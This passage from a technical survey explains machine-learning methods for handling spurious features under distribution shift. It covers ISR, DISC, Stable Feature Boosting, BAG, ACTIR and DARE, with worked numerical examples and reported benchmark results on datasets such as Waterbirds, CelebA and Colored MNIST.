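1. In each environment, average the inputs with label +1.
2. Use principal component analysis to rank the directions in which these averages vary.
3. Project every input onto the space perpendicular to the top $d_s$ directions.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the projected inputs from all environments.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, a stable feature followed by an unstable one. Examples with label +1 average (1, 2) in environment 1 and (1, 0.5) in environment 2. The averages differ by (0, 1.5), which points along the second axis. Removing that direction leaves only the stable feature.

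Now rotate the axes, so that the inputs become

$$x_1 = 0.8\,z_c - 0.6\,z_e, \qquad x_2 = 0.6\,z_c + 0.8\,z_e$$

The averages are now (−0.4, 2.2) and (0.5, 1.0). Both coordinates change between environments, so testing one input at a time would reject both. But the averages differ by (−0.9, 1.2), which is 1.5 times (−0.6, 0.8), the direction of the unstable feature after the rotation. The perpendicular direction is (0.8, 0.6), and $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ equals $z_c$.

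If both features have variance 1, the best classifier for environment 1 is 98.7% accurate there but 9.0% accurate in a new environment where the unstable mean is −2. A classifier that uses only the recovered feature is 84.1% accurate in both environments.

The method works for any invertible mixing, because the stable part cancels when we subtract one average from another:

$$\bar x_e - \bar x_{e'} = (A\mu_c + B\mu_e) - (A\mu_c + B\mu_{e'}) = B(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})$$

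Every difference therefore lies in the space spanned by the columns of $B$. If the rows of a matrix $P$ span the space perpendicular to those columns, then $PB = 0$ and $Px = PAz_c$. The projected inputs contain nothing from the unstable features and keep all the information in the stable ones, because $PA$ is invertible. Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, ordinary training on these inputs gives the best classifier that uses only stable features.

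The averages from $E$ environments have at most $E-1$ independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs at least $d_s+1$ environments to find all $d_s$ unstable directions. IRM has the same requirement in this model. With fewer environments, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the directions that visibly vary, which leaves some unstable features in place.

Averaging within one class is also important. In the first example, if half of the data points in environment 1 have label +1 but 80% do in environment 2, the averages over all points are (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.3). Their difference points mostly along the stable axis, because it mainly reflects the change in label proportions.

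### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov uses covariance matrices, which record how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. In the data model, the covariance of the examples with label +1 is

$$\Sigma_e = \sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$$

and subtracting one environment's matrix from another's again cancels the stable part:

$$\Sigma_{e_1} - \Sigma_{e_2} = (\sigma_{e_1}^2 - \sigma_{e_2}^2)\,BB^\top$$

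The algorithm decomposes this difference into eigenvectors and keeps the $d_c$ directions whose eigenvalues are closest to zero. It ranks the eigenvalues by absolute value because the variance along the other directions may rise or fall, making their eigenvalues positive or negative.

In the rotated example, let the stable variance be 1 in both environments, and let the unstable variance be 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. The covariance matrices and their difference are then

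$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.08 & -1.44 \\ -1.44 & 2.92 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.08 & -1.44 \\ -1.44 & 1.92 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference has eigenvalue 3 in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and eigenvalue 0 in the direction (0.8, 0.6). ISR-Cov keeps the second direction, as ISR-Mean did, and would keep it even if the two class means were identical.

In theory, ISR-Cov needs only two environments, however many unstable features there are. But this depends heavily on the assumption that all unstable features share one variance, $\sigma_e^2$, so that changing it affects every unstable direction. If only one of five unstable features changed in variance, the difference between the two environments' covariance matrices would reveal only that one.

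*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), the first ISR paper, credits a similar algorithm from about the same time to a revision of *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021), and notes that it makes stricter assumptions about the data. The main algorithm of *Iterative Feature Matching* matches the distributions of features across environments. Under a variant of the same data model, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with $d_s$.

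### Several classes and numerical labels

With more than two classes, each class can reveal different unstable directions. ISR-Multiclass finds the directions in which each class's average varies across environments, then combines them. Each of $k$ classes contributes up to $E-1$ directions, so the algorithm needs $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments. For five unstable features and three classes, it needs three environments instead of six. But the classes must not all shift in the same directions. In the two-class model above, the class means are exact opposites, so the second class adds no new directions.

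ISR-Regression is for numerical labels. Unlike ISR-Mean, it assumes that the stable features determine the label and that the unstable features depend on the stable ones in a way that changes between environments. The algorithm averages all the inputs in each environment and otherwise works like ISR-Mean. It also requires $d_s+1$ environments.

This version also requires the stable features to have the same average in every environment. For example, if houses are larger in one district than in another, ISR-Regression will treat size as at least partly unstable, even if the relation between size and price is the same in both. It can also miss unstable features whose averages don't change. In the small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, every variable averages zero in every environment, so ISR-Regression can't detect any unstable features.

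### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues tested the two-class algorithms on artificial data with five stable and five unstable features, 10,000 examples per environment, and between 2 and 10 environments. In some versions they applied a random rotation to the inputs. When the data closely followed the model but had equal variances across environments, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as the theory predicts, while IRM needed more. When they let the unstable variance differ between environments, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with only two.

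Both algorithms needed few environments on another dataset, modelled on the cows and camels example. Its five unstable features all switch sign together, so a single direction contains all their information about the label, which probably explains why so few were enough.

The variants also behaved roughly as predicted. With five unstable features, ISR-Multiclass reached the lowest possible error on three classes with about three environments, and on more than five classes with two. ISR-Regression matched the oracle with about $d_s+1$ environments, though the match was not always exact when there were at least as many unstable features as stable ones.

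These tests confirm the algebra, but they provide little evidence about photographs or text, where the relevant features are not linear functions of the pixels or words.

### Post-processing trained networks

For real data, Wang and colleagues apply ISR to the internal features of a network that someone has already trained, and replace only its output layer. They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds, where the environments are the two backgrounds.
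- CelebA, with the blond-hair task again and men and women as the environments.
- MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the environments are examples with and without such words.

They first trained networks with ERM, with reweighting (which gives rare groups more weight) or with group DRO. Worst-group accuracies before and after ISR were as follows:

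| Dataset | Training | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.93 | 76.10 | 82.46 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.69 | 88.02 | 88.67 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.79 | 90.42 | 91.00 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.39 | 55.39 | 79.73 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.44 | 90.08 | 88.84 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.22 | 90.95 | 90.38 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 65.95 | 72.60 | 74.21 |
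| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.73 | 67.87 | 66.34 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78.43 | 78.95 | 78.91 |

ISR helped ERM networks a great deal, by up to 33 points on CelebA, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the problem lies in the output layer. It helped group DRO networks much less, and ISR-Mean slightly lowered the score on Waterbirds. On all three datasets, an ERM network with ISR was still worse than a group DRO network without it. The main advantage of ISR here is that it takes little compute, since it doesn't require retraining the network.

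Average accuracy changed little in most cases, but ISR-Cov lowered the ERM network's average on CelebA from 95.12% to 90.12%. A classifier that can't use gender may do worse on the common groups.

#### What the environments were

In all three datasets, Wang and colleagues defined the environments by the values of the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean compares birds of one class over water with birds of the same class over land, so it uses background labels, as Group DRO does. These experiments therefore test whether ISR can remove a known bias from a network's features, not whether it can discover an unknown one.

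The environments also differ from those in the data model, where the strength of the link between background and label varies between environments. Here, each environment has only one background. The background is not unstable in the sense defined earlier, because we can identify the environment from it. ISR still removes it because inputs with the same label differ between environments.

The other semi-synthetic and real tests have the same limitation. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, ISR-Multiclass used the colour labels and raised an ERM network's average accuracy from 58.20% to 78.50%, compared with 99.03% for an oracle. For a regression task in which the colour of a clothing image was correlated with its rotation, Wang and colleagues formed environments by sorting the images by redness. For predicting law students' undergraduate grades, they used the two genders in the data as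 environments. ISR-Regression raised the ERM network's worst-group $R^2$ from 0.163 to 0.193, compared with 0.299 for the oracle.

ISR does not need this information for every example. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy from about 63% to 73.4% with background labels for only 10% of the training images. With labels for half the images, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%.

#### Choosing and shrinking the directions

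The number of unstable directions in a real network's features, $d_s$, is unknown. With only two environments, ISR-Mean can find just one direction, so Wang and colleagues set $d_s = 1$. For ISR-Cov, they tune $d_s$. If it is too small, part of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the algorithm removes useful information.

In practice they also shrink the features along the unstable directions instead of deleting them. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) explains the effect of shrinking. Suppose we multiply a feature by $\varepsilon$ and then train a classifier with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weights. To have the same influence as before, the feature needs a weight $1/\varepsilon$ times as large, which makes its penalty $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large. Shrinking a feature to a tenth of its size therefore multiplies the penalty for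 using it by 100. Without the penalty, a linear classifier could undo the shrinking by increasing the weight.

### When the comparison goes wrong

Estimates of means and covariances can be poor when there are many features and few examples. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA have 2,048 internal features, but Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds over land. If the features were independent with variance 1, sampling error alone would put the average of 56 images a distance of about 6 from the true mean, which could hide a substantial difference between environments. Wang and colleagues typically use principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions before applying ISR.

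Covariances are harder to estimate. With 56 examples, the typical error in a single feature's variance is about 19%, so variances of 1 and 1.1 would be hard to tell apart. When the variances are similar across environments, noise can make the stable directions seem to change as much as the unstable ones. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by applying ISR-Cov to several pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces, but this requires more than two environments.

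The choice between means and covariances can also affect accuracy. The first ISR paper applied both algorithms to frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With ordinary training of the output layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 52.96%. ISR-Mean raised it to 71.75%, and ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.76%. On the features of the ERM network, however, ISR-Cov had done better than ISR-Mean.

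Zhou and colleagues argue that methods based on simple statistics should suit datasets such as Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the unstable features are few and shift strongly. These methods are less suited to subtle shifts spread over many dimensions.

#### Stable features that shift

A more basic problem is that a feature can keep the same relation to the label while its own distribution changes. Suppose the stable feature in the first example has mean 1 and variance 1 in environment 1, and mean 2 and variance 2 in environment 2. With balanced labels, the log-odds of label +1 are $2z_c$ in both environments, so the feature is stable by definition. But the averages are now (1, 2) and (2, 0.5), which differ by (−1, 1.5).

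ISR-Mean removes that direction and keeps a multiple of $1.5z_c + z_e$, which averages 3.5 for label +1 in both environments. The kept feature therefore looks stable, but it partly depends on the unstable feature. In the new environment described earlier, where the stable mean is 1, the unstable mean is −2 and both variances are 1, a classifier based on the kept feature is 39% accurate, while one based on the stable feature alone would be 84.1% accurate.

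ISR therefore detects changes in the inputs for a given label, which do not always change what the inputs imply about the label. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* similarly reports that shrinking helps when the directions that distinguish environments are separate from those needed for the task, but hurts when they coincide.

#### A test with recorded hospitals

Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tested a simpler correction, with hospitals as the environments. They collected 5,036 microscope slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals and trained models to recognize cancer, testing each model on a hospital left out of training. They subtracted each hospital's mean from the frozen features of a pathology model, which shifts the features but,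 unlike ISR, removes no direction.

The gains in AUC, the probability that a random malignant slide ranks above a random normal one, were small. AUC rose from 0.820 to 0.827 for the paper's own model and from 0.843 to 0.851 for a simpler one, but fell from 0.839 to 0.837 for a third. The means also combined malignant and normal slides. About 49% of the slides from one hospital were malignant, compared with 29% to 37% at the others, so the correction may have removed some of the difference between cancer and normal tissue. Averaging within each class would avoid this, but it isn't possible for a new hospital without labels.

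### Comparing named concepts

The directions that ISR finds have no names, so users have to work out from examples what the algorithm removed. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) compare environments along directions that represent concepts, such as "bed" or "forest". Their method, DISC, uses 224 concepts, each with 200 images from an image generator. For each concept, they train a linear classifier on the network's internal representations to distinguish the concept's images from those of other concepts. They use the direction that best separates the two groups to represent the concept.

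DISC then measures how the role of each concept varies. For each environment $j$, it computes $M_j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer, which describes how training on that environment alone would change the layer. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, its sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\big[(v_i \cdot M_j^\top)_{y'}\big]$$

where $y'$ is the class with which the concept is most strongly associated. Suppose "bed" scores 0.9 for cats in one environment and 0.1 in another, while "whiskers" scores 0.5 and 0.6. The variances are 0.16 and 0.0025, so DISC would treat "bed" as the likely spurious concept. It would then blend images of beds into images of dogs, so that beds no longer indicate cats, and repeat the process during training.

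Wu and colleagues construct environments instead of using recorded ones. They cluster the examples of each class by an ERM network's features and predictions, then combine one cluster from each class to form an environment, with a new random combination each time. The evidence that a concept is unstable therefore depends on the clustering. Antlers are part of what makes an animal a deer, but only some deer have them, so clusters of deer with and without antlers could make "antlers" look spurious. Wu and colleagues partly guard against such errors by choosing which categories of concept to consider for each dataset, but that choice relies on human judgement.

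DISC did well compared with other methods of its time. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different settings, its worst-group accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 66.0% for group DRO and 62.1% for ERM. On Waterbirds, where Wu and colleagues also gave minority groups extra weight, it scored 88.7%, below group DRO's 90.6%. On skin-lesion images, it raised the AUC from ERM's 36.4% to 55.1%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

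The concept names are only approximate, so a user should read them as clues. Rulers were the strongest spurious attribute in the skin-lesion images, but the concept bank had no "ruler" concept, and DISC instead gave high scores to "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". The method can still work with a related concept when the exact one is missing. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank for Waterbirds, the top concepts became "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

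### Later methods based on subspaces

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) extends the comparison of covariances to features that a network is still learning. It uses recorded environments and looks for one set of axes that fits all their covariance matrices. In the ISR model, if the mixing is a pure rotation, the stable and unstable directions form such a set, and only the variances along the unstable directions change between environments. However, the method keeps all the axes and uses them as a shared coordinate system.

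It estimates covariances from small batches of training examples, which again works poorly when there are more features than examples. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that this limits how much of the shared structure the method can recover. Its own method instead learns one set of axes for all the data, using a measure of how widely the projected features spread.

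*Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes its own environments by altering each face image, then learns a projection of CLIP features that suppresses the differences between the original and altered versions. Both versions show the same face, so their differences cannot come from a change in the mix of faces or labels. But the method can only learn from the kinds of alteration its designers chose.

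In *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024) study linear regression on data collected over time, where stable features can shift. They allow the covariance of all the inputs to change and look for a part of the input space whose relation to the label stays constant. They use the covariance matrices from different times to split the inputs into parts that remain uncorrelated with each other, so they can estimate the constant and changing parts of the regression separately.

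The method also keeps the changing part. It estimates the constant coefficients from past data and the rest from a short window of recent labelled data. In one simulation with ten inputs, the constant part had seven dimensions, so the method had to estimate only three coefficients from the recent data instead of ten. With 6,000 past observations and windows of 30 recent ones, it predicted new labels better than a regression on the recent data alone.

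## Re-fitting unstable features to an unlabelled target

A classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate on Colored MNIST. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, so a classifier that predicts the opposite of the label each colour indicates would be 90% accurate. Methods that discard colour give up those 15 points. The method of Lazzaretto and colleagues needs recent labelled data, but a new environment often has many inputs and no labels.

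The inputs alone can be enough to re-fit an unstable feature. In the test environment, colour and shape point to different labels in 70% of the images. If we know that shape is usually right, we can infer that colour is usually wrong.

### The case for keeping unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained networks with ERM on several environments, froze their features, and fitted a new output layer to data from those environments and the target. This raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best methods of the time that had no target data, and usually did about as well as training the whole network with target data. As in Deng and colleagues' experiments on faces, the main problem was the output layer rather than the features.

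Discarding features can also hurt prediction more when the environments are varied. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) considers two groups of environments, where a different feature predicts the label in each group. It shows that a representation with the same relation to the label in every environment must suppress at least one of the two features.

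*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unstable feature is worth keeping if it adds information about the label once the stable features are known. For example, if a photograph shows only part of an animal, grass makes "cow" a reasonable guess. The difficulty is finding the right weight for the feature in each new environment.

### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduced Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which finds this weight without target labels. It has five steps:

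1. On the training environments, learn a stable predictor and a separate set of unstable features.
2. In the target, use the stable predictor to give each input a pseudo-label, which takes the place of the missing true label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct the new classifier's output for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the corrected prediction with the stable one.

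The first step minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(h_S \circ \Phi_S) + R^e\big(C(h_S \circ \Phi_S,\; h_U^e \circ \Phi_U)\big) + \lambda_S\, P_{\text{stability}} + \lambda_C\, P_{\text{independence}} \Big]$$

Here $\Phi_S$ and $\Phi_U$ are two parts of a network's output, meant to hold the stable and unstable features. All environments share the stable classifier $h_S$, but each has its own unstable classifier $h_U^e$. The function $C$ combines their predictions. The first term rewards a stable predictor that is accurate on its own, and the second rewards unstable features that add accuracy to it when their weights can differ between environments.

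The other two terms are penalties, with strengths $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_C$. For stability, Eastwood and colleagues mostly used the IRM penalty. The independence penalty comes from Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, and measures the size of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi_S \cdot (\Phi_U - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_U \mid Y])\big]$$

The penalty is zero if the two sets of features are independent given the label. It can also be zero when they are dependent, so a small penalty doesn't prove independence.

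In step 3, the new classifier needs to be fitted to the pseudo-labels on its own. If the combined prediction were fitted instead, the stable predictor would already explain the pseudo-labels as well as possible. Eastwood and colleagues prove that it would then be optimal for the unstable part to contribute nothing.

#### The correction and the combination rule

SFB's theory uses sampled pseudo-labels. If the stable predictor gives label 1 a probability of 75%, the pseudo-label $\hat Y$ is 1 with probability 75%. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of pseudo-labels that are right among examples whose true labels are 0 and 1. If the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, the pseudo-labels are equally accurate for every value of the unstable feature $X_U$, and so

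$$\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U] = \epsilon_1 \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] + (1-\epsilon_0)\big(1 - \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U]\big)$$

Solving for the true label gives the correction:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

The stable probabilities $p = \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S]$ are enough to compute the two accuracies without true labels. For example, $\epsilon_1 = \mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, with both averages taken over the target inputs. This works only if the stable predictor is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 75% of the inputs with a predicted probability of 75% have label 1.

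The last step adds the two predictions as log-odds:

$$\text{logit} \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U] = \text{logit} \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S] + \text{logit} \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] - \text{logit} \Pr[Y=1]$$

where $\text{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Each prediction already reflects how common label 1 is overall, and the subtraction avoids counting this twice.

#### A worked example

Suppose the labels are balanced and shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. A sampled pseudo-label agrees with shape 75% of the time as well, so it is right with probability

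$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

Now take red to be the colour that went with label 1 in training. In the target it agrees with the label 10% of the time, so a red digit has label 1 with probability 0.10. Among red digits, the share of pseudo-labels equal to 1 is

$$0.625 \times 0.10 + 0.375 \times 0.90 = 0.40$$

The correction recovers the true figure:

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = \frac{0.025}{0.25} = 0.10$$

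For a red digit whose shape suggests label 1, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of label 1, and colour gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 3 to 1 against, so the classifier follows the reversed colour correlation. It does so whenever shape and colour disagree, which raises accuracy from 75% to 90%.

Without the correction, colour would give odds of only 3 to 2 against shape's prediction, so the classifier would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would stay at 75%. The uncorrected classifier learns the right direction for colour but underestimates its strength.

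The stable feature can be weak as long as it beats chance and there are enough target inputs, but a weak one makes the correction very sensitive to sampling error. If the stable feature is right 75% of the time, the correction divides by 0.25, and with 1,000 red digits the typical error in the corrected figure is about 0.03. At 55%, the correction divides by 0.01 and the typical error rises to about 0.16.

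### Three conditions

Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB approaches the best possible classifier on the two sets of features as the number of unlabelled target inputs grows, provided that the unstable classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Stability.** The stable feature has the same relation to the label in the target as in training.
- **Informativeness.** The stable feature helps predict the label in the target.
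- **Conditional independence.** Once the label is known, the stable feature reveals nothing further about the unstable one.

None of these limits how far the unstable feature's relation to the label can move, and it can even reverse.

#### Why conditional independence matters

Let the stable feature $X_S$ and the unstable feature $X_U$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be their exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Together they determine the label, but neither predicts it alone. A classifier trained only on $X_U$ would therefore do no better than chance, even though $X_U$ supplies the information missing from $X_S$.

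This example also violates informativeness, so Eastwood and colleagues give another in which informativeness holds. In target A, the label is 1 when $X_S$ and $X_U$ are both 1. In target B, it is 1 when $X_S$ is 1 and $X_U$ is 0. $X_S$ predicts the label equally well in both targets and the unlabelled inputs look the same, but $X_U$ predicts the label in opposite directions. No method could distinguish the two targets using only the stable relation and the unlabelled inputs.

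SFB would merely miss an opportunity here, but a violation can also make it worse than the stable predictor. The following example applies the paper's formulas to a new case. Suppose the unstable feature is an imperfect copy of the stable one, agreeing with it 90% of the time and carrying no other information about the label. If the stable feature is right 75% of the time, the copy is right 70% of the time. The pseudo-labels match the copy 70% of the time too, so the uncorrected estimate is accurate. The correction turns it into

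$$\frac{0.70 + 0.625 - 1}{0.25} = 1.3$$

which SFB cuts down to 1. It then treats the copy as infallible, follows it everywhere, and falls from 75% to 70% accuracy.

#### A test that seems to violate the condition

Eastwood and colleagues also tested SFB on synthetic data in which the stable and unstable inputs are dependent given the label, and it still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. They suggest that the dependence may have been weak in the test environment, or that some milder condition is enough. They argue informally that the correction should usually bring the unstable classifier closer to the best one. But that argument covers only the decisions the unstable classifier makes on its own. In the example of the copy, those decisions were fine, and the harm came from the weight they received in the combination.

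The published equations suggest a simpler explanation. With $\oplus$ for exclusive or, the unstable input is

$$X_U = Y \oplus N \oplus X_S$$

where $N$ is random noise that is independent of $X_S$ and $Y$, and whose frequency changes between environments. Taking the exclusive or of the two inputs gives $X_U \oplus X_S = Y \oplus N$. This quantity is independent of $X_S$ given the label, exactly as the theorem requires. SFB learns its unstable features from the whole input, so its network could compute it.

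It probably did, because under these equations $X_U$ alone carries no information about the label and could not have produced the gain. If so, the experiment shows that SFB can find suitable features when the raw inputs are unsuitable, but not that it works with learned features that violate the condition.

### Results on images

On Colored MNIST, SFB came close to a classifier trained on labelled data from the test environment:

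| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 |
| IRM | 69.7 |
| SFB, stable predictor only | 70.6 |
| SFB | 88.1 |
| Oracle trained on greyscale images | 72.1 |
| Oracle trained on labelled target data | 89.9 |

The correction contributed much of the gain. With neither correction nor calibration, one round of pseudo-labels gave 78.0%. Adding the correction gave 83.4%, and calibrating the stable predictor as well gave 84.9%. Eastwood and colleagues then used the combined predictions as better pseudo-labels and repeated the process, which the theorem doesn't cover. Five rounds gave 88.7%, almost the same as re-fitting the unstable classifier with true labels (89.0%). The uncorrected version did better than the worked example predicts, probably because a real network is more confident about some shapes than others, and even an underconfident estimate from colour can change the prediction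 when the network is unsure about the shape.

The experiment was easier than a real application in two respects. Shape and colour were constructed to be independent given the label, so Eastwood and colleagues switched off the independence penalty. And although SFB re-fitted the colour classifier without target labels, they used labelled data from the test environment to choose settings for every method, such as the strength of the stability penalty. They call this "far from ideal".

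#### Comparison with a model that labels its own data

The usual way to adapt with pseudo-labels is to train a model on its own predictions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this as the most direct strategy and notes that the predictions can be noisy. Other methods correct the labels or get them from an external model. SFB instead keeps a separate stable predictor to supply the labels.

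Eastwood and colleagues compared SFB with an IRM network that updated all its layers using its own pseudo-labels, while varying how often colour agrees with the label in the target:

| Colour agrees with label | ERM | IRM | IRM with its own pseudo-labels | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 34.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
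| 10% | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

When colour strongly predicts the label, in either direction, the simpler method does nearly as well as SFB. When colour is uninformative, self-labelling lowers IRM's accuracy by about 6 points, while SFB loses almost nothing. The starting model also matters a great deal. When an ERM network trained on its own pseudo-labels, its accuracy at 10% agreement fell from 16.4% to 9.9%, because it had labelled the digits largely by colour.

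#### PACS and Camelyon17

PACS has seven classes of object in four styles. Each style serves in turn as the target, with the other three for training. Re-fitting improved SFB's own stable predictor in every case:

| Target style | ERM | IRM | SFB, stable only | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Art | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Cartoons | 74.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
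| Sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

Re-fitting gives gains of only 2 to 3 points, but they are consistent, and the images were not designed to satisfy the theorem's conditions. For art and cartoons, the stable predictor was slightly worse than ERM before adaptation, so discarding the unstable features would have hurt performance.

On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, the methods performed indistinguishably. ERM and IRM both scored 90.2%, and SFB scored 89.8% before re-fitting and 90.3% after. Eastwood and colleagues expect SFB to help only where enforcing stability improves on ERM, and enforcing stability brought no improvement here.

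### When the mix of labels changes

Li and colleagues criticize SFB for relying on a stable predictor that is both informative and unaffected by changes in how common each label is. The second requirement can fail even if cows look the same everywhere. If cows become more common, an animal with a given shape becomes more likely to be a cow, so $P(Y \mid X_S)$ changes and shape no longer meets SFB's definition of a stable feature.

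The cost can be large even in a simple case. Take the worked example again, but let 80% of the target digits have label 1 instead of 50%. Shape still matches each label 75% of the time, and colour 10% of the time. Applying SFB's formulas by hand, with unlimited target data, gives these results:

| | True value | SFB's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of digits with label 1 | 80% | 57.5% |
| Probability of label 1 for a red digit | 31% | 5% |
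| Probability of label 1 for a green digit | 97% | 76% |

SFB would be 73.5% accurate, slightly worse than shape alone at 75%. The reversed colour alone would give 90%, and the best use of both features would give 91.5%. More unlabelled data would not help, because the error comes from the stable predictor's outdated probabilities.

Li and colleagues address this in a method called Bias-Aware Generalization (BAG). It separates the content of an image from its context with a generative model, and learns the label proportions instead of treating them as fixed. It also uses the context to guess the environment, then averages the classifiers from the training environments accordingly:

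$$q(y \mid b) = \sum_e p(e \mid b)\, p(y \mid b, e)$$

where $b$ stands for the unstable features. This averaging doesn't depend on the stable features, so it can help when those are weak. They report that BAG consistently did better than SFB and methods that use only stable features.

On Colored MNIST, however, averaging alone would help little. Red and green are equally common in both training environments, so an image's colour doesn't show which environment it came from. Averaging the two classifiers would give colour a reliability of 85%, but its reliability in the target is only 10%. To adapt to this reversed relation between colour and label, BAG still needs its other component, which re-fits the unstable classifier with pseudo-labels, as SFB does.

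### Using a few target labels

Jiang and Veitch had earlier proposed a method, ACTIR, that also separates the two kinds of feature but re-fits the unstable part with labelled examples. In each environment $e$, its prediction in log-odds is

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X)$$

where $g$ is the stable predictor, $h$ holds the unstable features, and $M^e$ is a set of weights that depends on the environment. A linear adjustment has few weights to estimate, so a handful of labels can be enough.

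| | Before adaptation | With 10 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, IRM | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Synthetic data, ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Colored MNIST, ACTIR | 70.3 | 85.3 |

IRM gains nothing from the labels because its features no longer contain the unstable information. The synthetic data match the worked example, and on the same data SFB reached 89.2% without target labels. (The Colored MNIST scores are not comparable with SFB's, because the training environments differ.)

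ACTIR assumes that the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. SFB's conditions also allow stable features that cause the label. On the synthetic exclusive-or data, where the stable input causes the label, ACTIR scored only 43.5% before adaptation.

Tuning limits what we can conclude from ACTIR's results on real images. Jiang and Veitch reported 77.7% accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Eastwood and colleagues later raised ERM to about 90% by lowering the learning rate and stopping training earlier, a much larger gain than ACTIR's original lead over ERM.

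### Aligning environments instead of re-fitting

Rosenfeld and colleagues also keep the features that vary, but their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), assumes that environments distort a common set of features in different ways. It tries to undo the distortion before training a single classifier. For an environment with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$, the adjustment is

$$\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(x - \mu_e)$$

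which gives every environment a mean of zero and uncorrelated features with variance 1. If an unstable feature has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, ISR-Cov would remove it, while DARE would halve it in the second environment and keep it.

DARE doesn't need target labels, although the comparison in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* lists it as needing them. Rosenfeld and colleagues used target labels only in a separate experiment on output layers. For a new environment, DARE can use the average of the training covariances or estimate the covariance from unlabelled target inputs. In the basic version, the target's mean is unknown, so training requires the environment's mean to have no effect on the predictions.

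On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, DARE with averaged covariances beat ERM by about 3 points in each style when both used the same frozen features. The version that used unlabelled target data didn't outperform methods designed for that setting. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect it had too little data, since their guarantee requires the number of examples to grow with the square of the number of features.

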